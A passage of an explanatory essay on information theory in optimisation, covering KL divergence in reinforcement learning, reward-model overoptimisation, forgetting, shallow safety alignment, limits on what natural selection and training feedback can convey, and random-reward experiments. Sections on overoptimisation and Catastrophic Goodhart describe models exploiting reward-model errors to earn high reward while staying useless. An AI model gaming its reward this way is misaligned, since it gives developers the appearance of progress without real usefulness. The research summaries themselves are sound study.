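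Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the previous step's model, and the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Two models with a KL of 10 bits can therefore have undergone very different amounts of optimisation, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

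*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods' results, with the share of comparisons won, as judged by GPT-4, in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a theoretical explanation for the square root in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assume that the true rewards of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The optimum from the KL-penalty calculation then limits the gain in average reward to βD + σ²/(2β) for every positive β. The smallest of these limits is σ√(2D), so the gain can grow no faster than the square root of the KL. The limit also applies to the toy example, where the number of right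 traits has a standard deviation of 2.24 under fair coins. A shift of 10.6 bits, or 7.4 nats, can add at most 8.6 right traits, and the model with 90% on each trait adds 8.

The number of human comparisons also limits the gain. With M comparisons, of which a share p is relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Once the gain reaches this limit, more KL can't increase the true reward. The useful KL grows with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 3.3 bits.

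Aouad and colleagues tested the second ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score followed √(ln M) with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. But plain ln M reached 0.990, and their statistical test couldn't distinguish the two. The test favoured the square root for the larger proxies when the comparisons contained no errors. This is strong evidence that returns diminish steeply with more comparisons, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The team selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model, so it is still unknown whether training a model by reinforcement learning gives the same result.

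### KL and forgetting

Training on a new task often damages abilities the model already had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that KL predicts the damage. They trained copies of a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning with a yes/no reward and no KL penalty. When both groups did equally well on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less on unrelated tests.

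To look for the cause, they took a small network trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any digit of the right kind as an answer, and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL on the digit task, whichever training method they used, with an R² of 0.96. Measures of how much the weights had changed gave an R² of 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the fit with KL was weaker, at 0.71.

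In the digit task, two equally accurate models can also differ in KL. Suppose the network starts by giving all ten digits the same probability. If training makes it answer pictures of even digits only with even digits, all equally likely, the shift is 1 bit. If training makes it always answer "4", the network is no more accurate but the shift is 3.3 bits. Reinforcement learning tends towards the solution with the smaller KL because it samples the model's own answers and makes the successful ones more likely, while supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards the labels in its examples. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this tendency for a simplified case. They also constructed the labels with the smallest possible KL, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that the distribution the model ends up with matters more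 for forgetting than the algorithm does.

Their predictor is a KL divergence averaged under the starting model, while the KL in Gao's curves is averaged under the trained model. For the toy model with 90% on each trait, their direction gives 14.7 bits instead of 10.6. The choice made little difference in the digit experiment, where the usual direction still had an R² of 0.93.

Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), reinforcement learning again gave smaller shifts and less forgetting, but the correlation between KL and forgetting across all models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, and some larger shifts came with less forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a possible reason. It proves that the KL measured on the old task limits how much performance on that task can drop. Keeping the KL small on the new task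 protects the old one only if the two tasks' prompts are similar enough.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also gives a theoretical account of why the two training methods differ. It finds that supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone can remove an old behaviour entirely, while reinforcement learning whose target explicitly includes the old behaviour hardly disturbs it if the old and new behaviours are far apart. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives further predictions by assuming the link between KL and forgetting, so it adds no independent evidence for that link.

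### Where in an answer the shift falls

Because the KL of an answer is a sum over tokens, researchers can see where in the answer the models differ. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the Llama-2 and Gemma chat models, which have had safety training, with their base models. They measured the KL at each token of fixed, harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. For both families, the KL was much higher in the first few tokens than later.

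One reason may be how refusals begin. The Llama chat model opened its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The base model had already learned from ordinary text how such sentences continue. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2%. Once training has made the opening likely, the rest of the refusal needs little change. For example, if the base model refuses one time in eight and training makes it always refuse, the whole shift of 3 bits can happen at the first word.

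These values measure how the two models differ on harmful answers that another model wrote, most of which the chat model would almost never produce. Adding up the values therefore doesn't give the KL over the chat model's own answers.

This concentration depends on the kind of training. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes training a model to reason about safety before answering. The trained model's KL from the base model stayed high throughout its responses to safety prompts and low throughout its responses to general prompts.

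Other kinds of post-training also leave most tokens almost unchanged. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that chat models and their base models agree on the most likely next token at most positions. The differences are mainly in stylistic words and safety disclaimers, and they matter more near the beginning of an answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a similar pattern after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Over 83% of positions showed almost no shift with the DAPO training method, and over 98% with SimpleRL. These figures use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL, so they don't convert directly into the bits used here.

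### What KL leaves out

KL counts every change in the outputs, including changes that nobody cares about. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), supervised fine-tuning moved a model's token choices much further from the base model than reinforcement learning did, and a substantial part of the difference was in how the model presented its answers. *EOPSA* (2026) compares a model in safety training with the teacher it was learning from. Where the two differed, safety-related tokens made up 29% of the tokens and 48% of the KL. The other 52% of the KL came from tokens that the paper treats as stylistic noise.

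Meanwhile, a change that matters a great deal may hardly register if the behaviour is rare. The following figures assume that training leaves everything else in proportion:

| Change from the starting model | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| A phrase that opened one answer in 1,000 now opens every answer | 10 bits |
| Each of the 20 toy traits goes from 50% to 90% | 10.6 bits |
| A harmful action goes from one answer in a billion to one in 1,000 | 0.02 bits |
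| A harmful action goes from one answer in 1,000 to none | 0.001 bits |

A new catchphrase therefore adds about as much to the KL as the whole toy character, and several hundred times as much as making a harmful action a million times more frequent. Averaging over prompts can hide even more. If training changes the answers to only one prompt in a million, a shift of 20 bits on that prompt adds 0.00002 bits to the average, and the prompt probably isn't in the test set. A small KL also doesn't show that further training could easily undo the change. Reversal experiments are needed to test that.

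Making a rare output much more likely can add very little KL, which is a problem for the KL penalty too. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a worthless answer a reward of a million. Raising that answer's probability from one in a billion to one in 1,000 adds about 1,000 to the average reward for only 0.02 bits of KL. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models examined in the paper seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which weakening the penalty can make the optimal model arbitrarily useful, but the paper warns that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors.

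## How much information natural selection can accumulate

The KL divergence measures how far an optimisation process has moved the outcomes, but not how fast it could have moved them or what resources that would have required. Biologists have studied both questions for natural selection since 1961.

### Kimura and the cost of replacing a gene variant

When a better variant of a gene spreads, carriers of the old variant die earlier or have fewer offspring. The substitutional load is how much less fit the population is than one in which everybody has the better variant. J. B. S. Haldane showed that the total number of selective deaths, which counts both the early deaths and the missing offspring, doesn't depend on the strength of selection. Kimura then pointed out that this total equals the information gained by fixing the variant, according to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary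 biology* (2011).

The simplest case, with one copy of the gene per organism, shows why. Suppose a fraction x of the population has the better variant, which gives a growth advantage of s per generation. The load is s(1 − x) per generation, and x grows at the rate sx(1 − x). If the variant starts at frequency p and takes over, the total load is

∫ s(1 − x) dt = ∫ dx/x = ln(1/p)

where the second integral runs from p to 1. A smaller advantage means a smaller load in each generation but proportionally more generations, so s cancels. Without selection, a variant at frequency p has a probability p of taking over by chance, and the surprisal of that event is log₂(1/p). This is the total load converted from nats to bits. A variant that starts in one organism out of 1,000 costs 6.9 nats and yields 10 bits.

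Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, used this relation to estimate a rate. He took the load to be 0.199 per generation, which gives 0.199/ln 2, or about 0.29 bits per generation. He concluded that higher animals may have accumulated on the order of 10⁸ bits since the beginning of the Cambrian, 500 million years ago. At that rate, this takes about 350 million generations of a year and a half each. Kimura derived the value 0.199 from his hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates and similar quantities to minimise the total load, rather than from measurement, so the estimate depends on that hypothesis.

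### Worden's speed limit

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (2022), Robert Worden restates and defends a bound he first published in 1995. It concerns what he calls genetic information in the phenotype, which is everything observable about an organism, including its body and behaviour. This information measures how narrowly a species' traits cluster. A species with only blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown. Halving the spread of body weights also adds a bit.

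Worden's limit on the long-term information gain is about log₂(n/2) bits per generation, where n is the average number of offspring per mating pair. In a population of constant size, two of the n offspring reproduce. With 16 offspring, that is one in eight, or 3 bits. Yudkowsky used the same arithmetic in his 2007 post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* to estimate the selection pressure on mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, shared among all the traits under selection.

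Real evolution should be slower than the limit. Worden imagines a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. All 40 bits would almost never come together by chance, so he splits the change into ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. One individual in 16 has the right form for the first stage by chance, and this form takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, so selection accumulates the 40 bits at about 0.03 bits per generation.

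Worden says his 1995 derivation covers sexual reproduction and finite populations, but he concedes that it wasn't a rigorous proof.

### MacKay's reply

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model with a far higher rate. Each genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. In every generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies before reproducing. The population gains at most about 1 bit per generation if new variety comes only from mutation, but on the order of √G bits if it comes from recombination, the mixing of two parents' genomes in their children. With Worden's figure of 10⁸ bits for the human genome, that is on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

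The square root comes from the spread of fitness. In a random population, the number of good sites has a standard deviation of √G/2, and keeping the better half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations. Recombination then combines the surviving variants in new ways, which restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can make a similar gain. Without recombination, good variants that arise in different family lines can't come together in one organism.

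If we treat the toy example's 20 traits as 20 sites, keeping the better half of a large random population raises the average from 10 good sites to 11.8. MacKay's measure counts good sites, which aren't the same as bits of KL divergence. After recombination, each site is good 59% of the time instead of 50%, a divergence of only 0.02 bits per site, or about 0.45 bits in total. This first-generation total is about the same for any genome length. Later generations add more, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift from 50%. Perfecting all G sites takes on the order of √G generations, so the average rate is still on the order of √G bits per generation.

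Worden objects that MacKay never properly defined the information, since only a privileged observer could know which sites are good. Worden also calls it "absurd" to add up fitness site by site, because a protein's folding isn't a sum of contributions from its parts, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every step does. Worden argues that fitness is at the very least a product, so a single factor of zero makes it zero.

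Multiplying fitness effects instead of adding them doesn't by itself refute MacKay. His model uses fitness only to rank individuals, and if every good site multiplies fitness by the same factor, the ranking is the same as with a sum. The objection is stronger where a single wrong part makes an organ useless. MacKay claimed only that the effects of many small changes combine roughly linearly, which is plausible for traits such as height but not for building an eye from nothing. Worden also can't see how sex could speed up the spread of an existing variant, but his ten stages happen one after another, whereas recombination lets many variants spread at the same time and end up in the same genomes.

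MacKay attributed the disagreement to another assumption. In his model individuals compete, whereas in Worden's an individual's genes determine its chance of having children regardless of its competitors. Worden considers this difference irrelevant. LessWrong's summary of the debate reports that simulations did not support Yudkowsky's version of the mathematical argument for the strict limit.

### Population size times the cost of selection

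*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) supplies the definition that Worden found missing. Because evolution involves chance, replicate populations under identical conditions would end up with different gene frequencies. Selection makes some of these outcomes more likely. The information is the KL divergence between the distribution of gene frequencies with selection and the distribution without it. This definition doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which variants are good.

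They measure the cost of selection in the same unit. Suppose genotype g, a particular version of the genome, has frequency x(g) and relative fitness w(g), where the average fitness is 1. The cost is

C = Σ x(g) w(g) log₂ w(g)

The cost of selection is the divergence between the distributions of a parent drawn with selection and a parent drawn at random. If only the fitter half of the population reproduces, the cost is exactly 1 bit. In a population of N individuals, the information gained in one generation is at most kN times the expected cost, where k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents of each individual.

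To prove the bound, Hledík and colleagues split the divergence of a population's entire history in two ways. It equals the divergence at the start plus the costs of all the generations. It also equals the divergence at the end plus a term for selection's effect on the path apart from its effect on the endpoint. This last term can't be negative, so the information gained, which is the rise in divergence from start to end, is at most the total cost. The gain falls short of the total cost when selection changes the path but not the endpoint, for example by speeding the spread of a variant that would have taken over anyway.

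A small case shows how much this waste can matter. In an asexual population of 100, a new variant starts as a single copy and either takes over or disappears, with no further mutation. Without selection it takes over 1% of the time. If selection raises this probability to f, the information gained is

f log₂(100f) + (1 − f) log₂[100(1 − f)/99]

| Advantage of the variant | Chance of taking over | Information (bits) | Total cost (bits) | Information per unit of cost |
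|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2% | 0.0056 | 0.000058 | 97 |
| 3% | 5.8% | 0.081 | 0.0010 | 77 |
| Only its carriers reproduce | 100% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1 |

The chances and costs in the first two rows come from the standard approximation for weak selection. In the last row, the variant takes over in a single generation, and selection steers all 100 draws of a parent to settle one outcome. About 1,200 independent variants like the one in the first row would carry the same 6.6 bits at a total cost of only 0.07.

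Kimura's and Worden's limits therefore apply to strong selection in models that leave out chance. The newer bound is about N times higher, but a population can approach it only if selection on each site is weak. For humans, Hledík and colleagues assume an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of selection of 0.03 bits. The bound is then 600 bits per generation, which would allow selection to specify 10% of the genome in a million generations. They doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

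Genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions to a problem on a computer, have to evaluate every candidate in the population. A larger population raises the bound on how many bits selection can add, but it also requires more evaluations.

### Keeping information against mutation

Mutation keeps damaging what selection has built up, so selection must continue even when the population no longer improves. Consider a site with two variants and a mutation rate of μ per generation. Strong selection removes every harmful mutation as it arises. This maintains one bit per site and yields about ln 2/μ bits per unit of selection cost, whatever the population size. Weak selection only makes the better variant somewhat more common, but in a population of size N it yields up to N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)] bits per unit of cost. With N = 100 and μ = 0.0001, strong selection yields about 6,900 bits per unit of cost and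 weak selection yields up to about 960,000.

Weak selection requires little variation in fitness when mutations are rare, because the population then usually has just one variant at a given site. While all individuals share that variant, the site causes no differences in fitness. Selection acts only in the occasional periods when two variants are present, and a slight bias in which one replaces the other is enough to make the better variant more common in the long run.

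Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 sites, free recombination and a 1% advantage for each good variant. The population maintained 88 bits at a selection cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. Each site carried 0.088 bits, equivalent to having the good variant about 67% of the time instead of 50%. By the strong-selection formula, reliably keeping the good variant at 88 sites would also maintain 88 bits, but at about 50 times the cost.

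These savings have limits. When total selection in the simulations was strong, chance associations between sites made selection less efficient. At every cost of selection, populations without recombination maintained less information than those with it. Hledík and colleagues give no general upper bound on the information selection can maintain, like the one for accumulation.

Counting the sites that selection visibly protects may miss much of the information, because the bits can be spread so thinly. The count can also greatly overstate the information. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, consider a genome of 5 million sites in which every site alters the effect of every other. A population that starts from a random genome needs only about 17 beneficial mutations to reach a point where no single change helps. Any further change is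 then harmful, so selection protects every site. At two bits per site, because DNA has four letters, the count would be 10 million bits, although nearly the whole sequence is still random.

### Populations, genotypes and phenotypes

Hledík and colleagues apply their definition at three levels. Population-level information compares the frequencies of all genotypes in the population, genotype-level information compares the genome of one randomly chosen individual, and phenotype-level information compares that individual's observable traits. Population-level information is always at least as large as genotype-level information, which is always at least as large as phenotype-level information. The bound on accumulation therefore limits all three over the long run if they start from zero.

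Population-level information can be much larger than genotype-level information. Suppose that, without selection, a fair coin flip decides whether each individual in a population of ten has variant A or B. With selection, all ten have the same variant, which is equally likely to be A or B. A randomly chosen individual still has A half the time, so the genotype-level information is zero. But only 2 of the 1,024 possible coin-flip sequences make all ten alike, so the population-level information is 9 bits.

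Information can also be lost between genotype and phenotype, because different genomes may produce the same trait or the trait may vary for other reasons. The result also depends on what the researcher measures. If selection makes each of the 20 toy traits right 90% of the time, independently, the genotype carries 10.6 bits. A researcher who records only one trait finds 0.53 bits. Recording the number of right traits is enough to find all 10.6, because selection here treats all patterns with the same number of right traits alike.

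Worden and MacKay disagreed partly because they measured information at different levels, Worden in traits and MacKay at sites in the genome. Traits are often easier to measure. Researchers have recorded how active a gene is in yeast and bacteria when random DNA sequences control it, which shows approximately how active it would be without selection. Comparing this with the activity that a healthy cell needs gives a minimum for the information in the genome, even when nobody can list all the genomes that would work.

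## How many bits a label or a reward can carry

The bounds on natural selection relate the information a population gains to the cost of selection. In model training, the corresponding resource is feedback, the labels or rewards that indicate which answers the developers want. If the training algorithm starts with no information about the target, it can't learn more about it than the feedback contains.

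We can show this in the toy example by counting. Suppose the target is one of the 2²⁰ patterns, chosen at random, and the algorithm receives m pass/fail verdicts on patterns it tries. There are at most 2ᵐ sequences of verdicts. An algorithm that makes no random choices always ends with the same pattern after the same sequence, so it can end with at most 2ᵐ different patterns. With ten verdicts, it can end with at most 1,024 of the roughly one million patterns, so its chance of ending with the target is at most 1 in 1,024. Random choices during training can't raise this chance.

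The general form uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(F) of the feedback F is its average surprisal. The mutual information I(T; M) is the average number of bits that the trained model M reveals about the target T. The limit is then

I(T; M) ≤ I(T; F) ≤ H(F)

The first step is an application of the data-processing inequality, since processing data can't add information about where the data came from. The second step holds because feedback can't provide more bits about the target than the feedback itself contains.

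This limits what a model learns about the target, but not how far its output distribution shifts. An algorithm that ignores all feedback and always produces the same arbitrary pattern shifts the outputs by 20 bits of KL divergence, yet it learns nothing about the target and matches it in only about one in a million cases.

### Labels, verdicts and scores

A label shows the model the right answer. If the model gave that answer a probability of p, the label provides −log₂ p bits. A pass/fail reward provides −log₂ p bits when the model passes and −log₂(1 − p) when it fails, where p is now the pass rate. The average is the binary entropy of the pass rate:

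H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit on average, when the model passes half the time. It carries 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 10% or 90%, and 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%. If the model always fails, the reward carries no information, so the model learns nothing from its failures.

In the toy example, the amount of information depends on what the developers reveal about each try:

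| Feedback on the first try | Average information |
|---|---|
| The full target pattern | 20 bits |
| A separate verdict on each trait | 20 bits |
| The number of traits right | 3.2 bits |
| A pass only if all 20 traits are right | 0.00002 bits |

A pass under the all-or-nothing reward would provide 20 bits, but it happens only once in about a million tries. Each failure rules out one pattern and provides about 0.0000014 bits. An algorithm that never repeats a failed guess needs about 524,000 tries on average. If the reward is instead the number of right traits, the algorithm can change one trait at a time, keep the change if the score rises, and find the target within 21 tries.

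*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested this gap in 60 training runs in which a model had to memorise a random value between 1 and N. The post predicted that the number of attempts needed would not grow with N if the model saw the value itself, but would grow in proportion to N if the model learned only whether its guess was right. It reports that the results matched this prediction.

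However, it also describes the reward as "too high/too low", which would allow much faster learning than a right/wrong verdict. Both carry at most one bit per guess, but with "too high/too low" feedback, an algorithm that halves the remaining range each time can find one value among a million in 20 guesses. How fast a model can learn therefore depends on whether its tries are informative, as well as on the maximum number of bits per reward.

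### One bit per episode

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the reward. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy-gradient methods, which make an answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward across those attempts.

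John Schulman used this to estimate the information in a training run in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). An update G is the product of two factors. One is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled answer more likely, which depends on the answer and the current model but not on what the reward function R prefers. The advantage is therefore the only part that brings in new information about R, which gives

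I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv)

If the advantage can take B different values, its entropy is at most log₂ B bits, regardless of the model's size or the answer's length. For a pass/fail task, this limit is roughly one bit per episode.

Thinking Machines compared training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model with training only a LoRA adapter, a small set of numbers added to the frozen model. One of the experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. Even the smallest adapter, of rank 1 with about 3 million numbers, reached the same accuracy as full training. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, received about 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million episodes.

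These totals are upper limits. If the model passes only 10% of the time, the 320,000 episodes carry at most 150,000 bits. If all 32 attempts at a problem fail, every advantage in the group is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. At a pass rate of 1%, this happens to 72% of groups.

The adapter result is consistent with a low count but doesn't confirm the figure of one bit. An adapter with 3 million parameters can store much more than 320,000 bits, so it could have matched full training even if each episode had provided several bits.

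Thinking Machines also say the limit isn't fundamental to reinforcement learning. An algorithm that trains the model to predict what it will observe, as well as to earn rewards, could learn much more from each episode.

### Comparing rewards with pretraining

In pretraining, every token of text is a label. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares this with reinforcement learning. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. The average falls to about 11 bits once the model accounts for how common each token is, and Ord estimates it at about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

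In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. A pass/fail reward provides less than 0.0001 bits per token when episodes are longer than 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that an episode of a long software task could take a million tokens, which would give less than one bit per million tokens. He concludes that the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

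Ord checks his figure of 3 bits against the size of GPT-4, which he estimates at a trillion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, that is 3 bits of storage per token of text. But research cited by Thinking Machines found that networks store only about 2 bits per parameter, which would reduce storage to 0.2 bits per token. That is still 2,000 times as much per token as a reward provides in an episode of 10,000 tokens, so Ord's main conclusion holds, though the ratio is smaller.

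A reward can't be more informative than a label, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether the model passed. It is easy to conclude the opposite when comparing the two at the same pass rate. If the right answer has a probability of 0.9, the label provides 0.15 bits, while the binary entropy of a 90% pass rate is 0.47 bits, so rewards seem more informative when the model is usually right.

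The error is to compare the surprisal of one outcome with an average over several. The 0.15 bits apply only when the likely answer turns out to be right, whereas the 0.47 bits include the rare and surprising failures. Suppose instead that there are three possible answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that these probabilities are accurate. A label provides 1.30 bits on average. To get a reward, the model must first choose an answer, and its choice determines the chance of passing:

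0.6 × H(0.6) + 0.3 × H(0.3) + 0.1 × H(0.1) = 0.89 bits

With only two possible answers, a failure reveals the right one, and labels and rewards provide the same amount.

The difference between a label and a reward is greatest when the model is almost always wrong. If the right answer is a single token with a probability of one in 100,000, the label provides 16.6 bits and the reward about 0.0002. The model would need about 300,000 tries to have a 95% chance of passing at least once. Training from such a start would spend most of its time where rewards carry almost no information if every tenfold rise in the pass rate took the same amount of computing, but that assumption is doubtful. The known regularities relate computing to a model's prediction error, and going from 90% to 99% may take as much computing as going from 0% to 90%.

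Ord cautions that his comparison uses upper limits on how much a model could learn, and that real training may fall short of them by different amounts. Some bits are also more useful than others, because whether the model solved the task is nearly always relevant, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely is.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth. For example, DeepMind's Go program was far better than any human at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. He expects models to gain fewer unplanned abilities as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from the number of bits, because a few bits can change behaviour broadly if they affect something that many tasks share.

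### Why a few bits can be enough

Some bits are more valuable than others, which may explain much of the success of reinforcement learning. Pretraining teaches a model to predict every token, including names, dates and turns of phrase that have nothing to do with solving a given task. A pass/fail reward depends only on whether the attempt succeeded, so it provides far fewer bits, but nearly all of them concern what the developers want. The updates are still noisy, because a single reward for a long answer doesn't show which steps helped.

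A few bits can also be enough because the model already has most of the behaviour. Suppose the base model's toy characters are good in all 20 ways half the time and bad in all 20 the other half. A single pass/fail verdict then determines all 20 traits. The weights already described the good character, so the reward only had to select it.

We can't compare the total number of reward bits directly with a KL divergence, because the divergence is an average per answer, while the reward bits add up over training. For example, a few hundred rewards that teach a model to show its working may shift its answer to every mathematics question by several bits.

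Reinforcement learning can select a behaviour only if it turns up often enough to earn rewards. It would be a very slow way to teach a model English from nothing, because random strings of tokens would almost never earn a reward. Developers can make rewards more informative by first training the model on examples that resemble the task, or by choosing problems it solves about half the time. More attempts at each problem also help, since a group of 32 is more likely to include a success than a single attempt. At a pass rate of 1%, the group provides up to 2.6 bits, 32 times as much as one attempt.

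Developers can also give more detailed rewards. A verdict on each step of an argument provides up to one bit per step, and feedback on every token can provide more. A reward stored as a 32-bit number can in theory carry up to 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion parameters learned to answer questions with a search tool. Its average exact-match score rose from 9% to between 27% and 31%, depending on the reward. Of the three rewards tested, the one that credited only exact matches with the reference answer did worst in every run, even on exact matches. The paper suggests that this reward varied too little within each group of attempts, but doesn't establish this. It tested one small model on one training set with three random seeds.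 According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), it is still an open question when pass/fail rewards are enough and when a model needs richer feedback.

### Training on random rewards

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, assigned each reward at random to test whether the bits in the rewards determine how much a model improves. If they do, random rewards should never help, because they contain no information about the right answers.

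They first proved that such rewards carry no information about correctness. Let R be the reward and C the correctness of an answer. If the draw is independent of the question, the answer and all earlier training, then

I(R; C | history, question) = 0

Nothing in training uses the answer key, so replacing it with a different one would not change the distribution of training runs. The rewards can still have an entropy of one bit each, so H(F) can be large even when they carry no information about the target.

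The experiment used versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, that its developers saved at different points in training. Each version then received 500 steps of reinforcement learning on artificially generated arithmetic problems, with either true or random rewards. "Mid-training" is a stage after pretraining that uses less text, chosen more carefully.

| Version of the model | Average gain with true rewards | Average gain with random rewards |
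|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| After 5 billion tokens of mid-training | | 26.8 points |

The last version started at 13.5% accuracy. Four of its eight runs with random rewards ended between 59% and 77.5%, and these account for the large average gain. The effect was also unstable across twelve mid-training versions. The average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three versions.

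The averages are better evidence than the best runs, because picking the best of eight runs by checking their answers introduces up to 3 bits of information about correctness, even though the rewards contained none.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the later version improved only because it wrote better answers for the random rewards to reinforce. They saved answers from two versions of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, and assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both versions on each set of answers 16 times, with the same rewards for both. On the earlier version's answers, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On the later version's answers, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points. The later version therefore gained more from the same data.

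The prompt mattered too. Another test replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens, leaving nothing to solve. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one model's accuracy on real test questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. These ranges cover 32 runs, so 68.5% is again a best case, but the contrast suggests that the instruction elicited behaviour that the random updates could strengthen.

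Gains under random rewards have other explanations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found signs that Qwen 2.5 was retrieving memorised answers, which could happen if test questions had leaked into its pretraining text. Leaked answers can't fully explain the gains on newly generated arithmetic, but memorisation and the effect Mao and colleagues describe may occur in different models. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their effect could be superficial, for example if the model only learned to produce its answers more reliably.

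None of this violates the limit on what feedback can teach, because that limit assumed the model started without knowledge of the target. The target in the toy example is a random pattern, but the answer to an arithmetic problem follows from the question, so it has zero bits of surprisal for anyone who knows the question and can do the calculation. The base model may already have most of the ability it needs, and training can make that ability easier to use without teaching it which answers are right. Reward bits therefore limit how much the model learns about an unknown target, but not how much its accuracy can change.

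The pass rate isn't enough to predict the result of training either. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that both started with a pass rate of 3.5%, where a pass/fail reward provides at most about 0.2 bits. With the same true rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other.

### Recovering the result from stored answers

Another way to separate rewards from changes in behaviour is to reproduce the changes without the rewards. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every answer a model wrote during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They then trained the original base model to imitate all these answers, right and wrong alike, without any rewards. They made one update for each step's batch, in the original order.

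With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the copy's accuracy stayed close to the original's throughout training. On four tests of mathematics, science and logic, the average gap was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points.

Imitation works here because each batch comes from the model as it was at that step. The first batch comes from the base model, so on average the copy learns nothing from it. After the first reward-based update, the original model writes slightly better answers, and the copy learns what changed from the next batch. If the copy fitted every batch perfectly, it would always be one step behind the original.

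Repeating the original reinforcement learning on the stored answers, this time with their rewards, worked much worse, with accuracy falling to nearly zero by step 100. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the average reward that the algorithm subtracts. In ordinary training, the subtraction's effect cancels out on average because the answers come from the model itself. Once the copy differs slightly from the model that wrote the answers, the effect no longer cancels and pushes the two further apart. A standard correction for the mismatch delayed the failure until about step 600.

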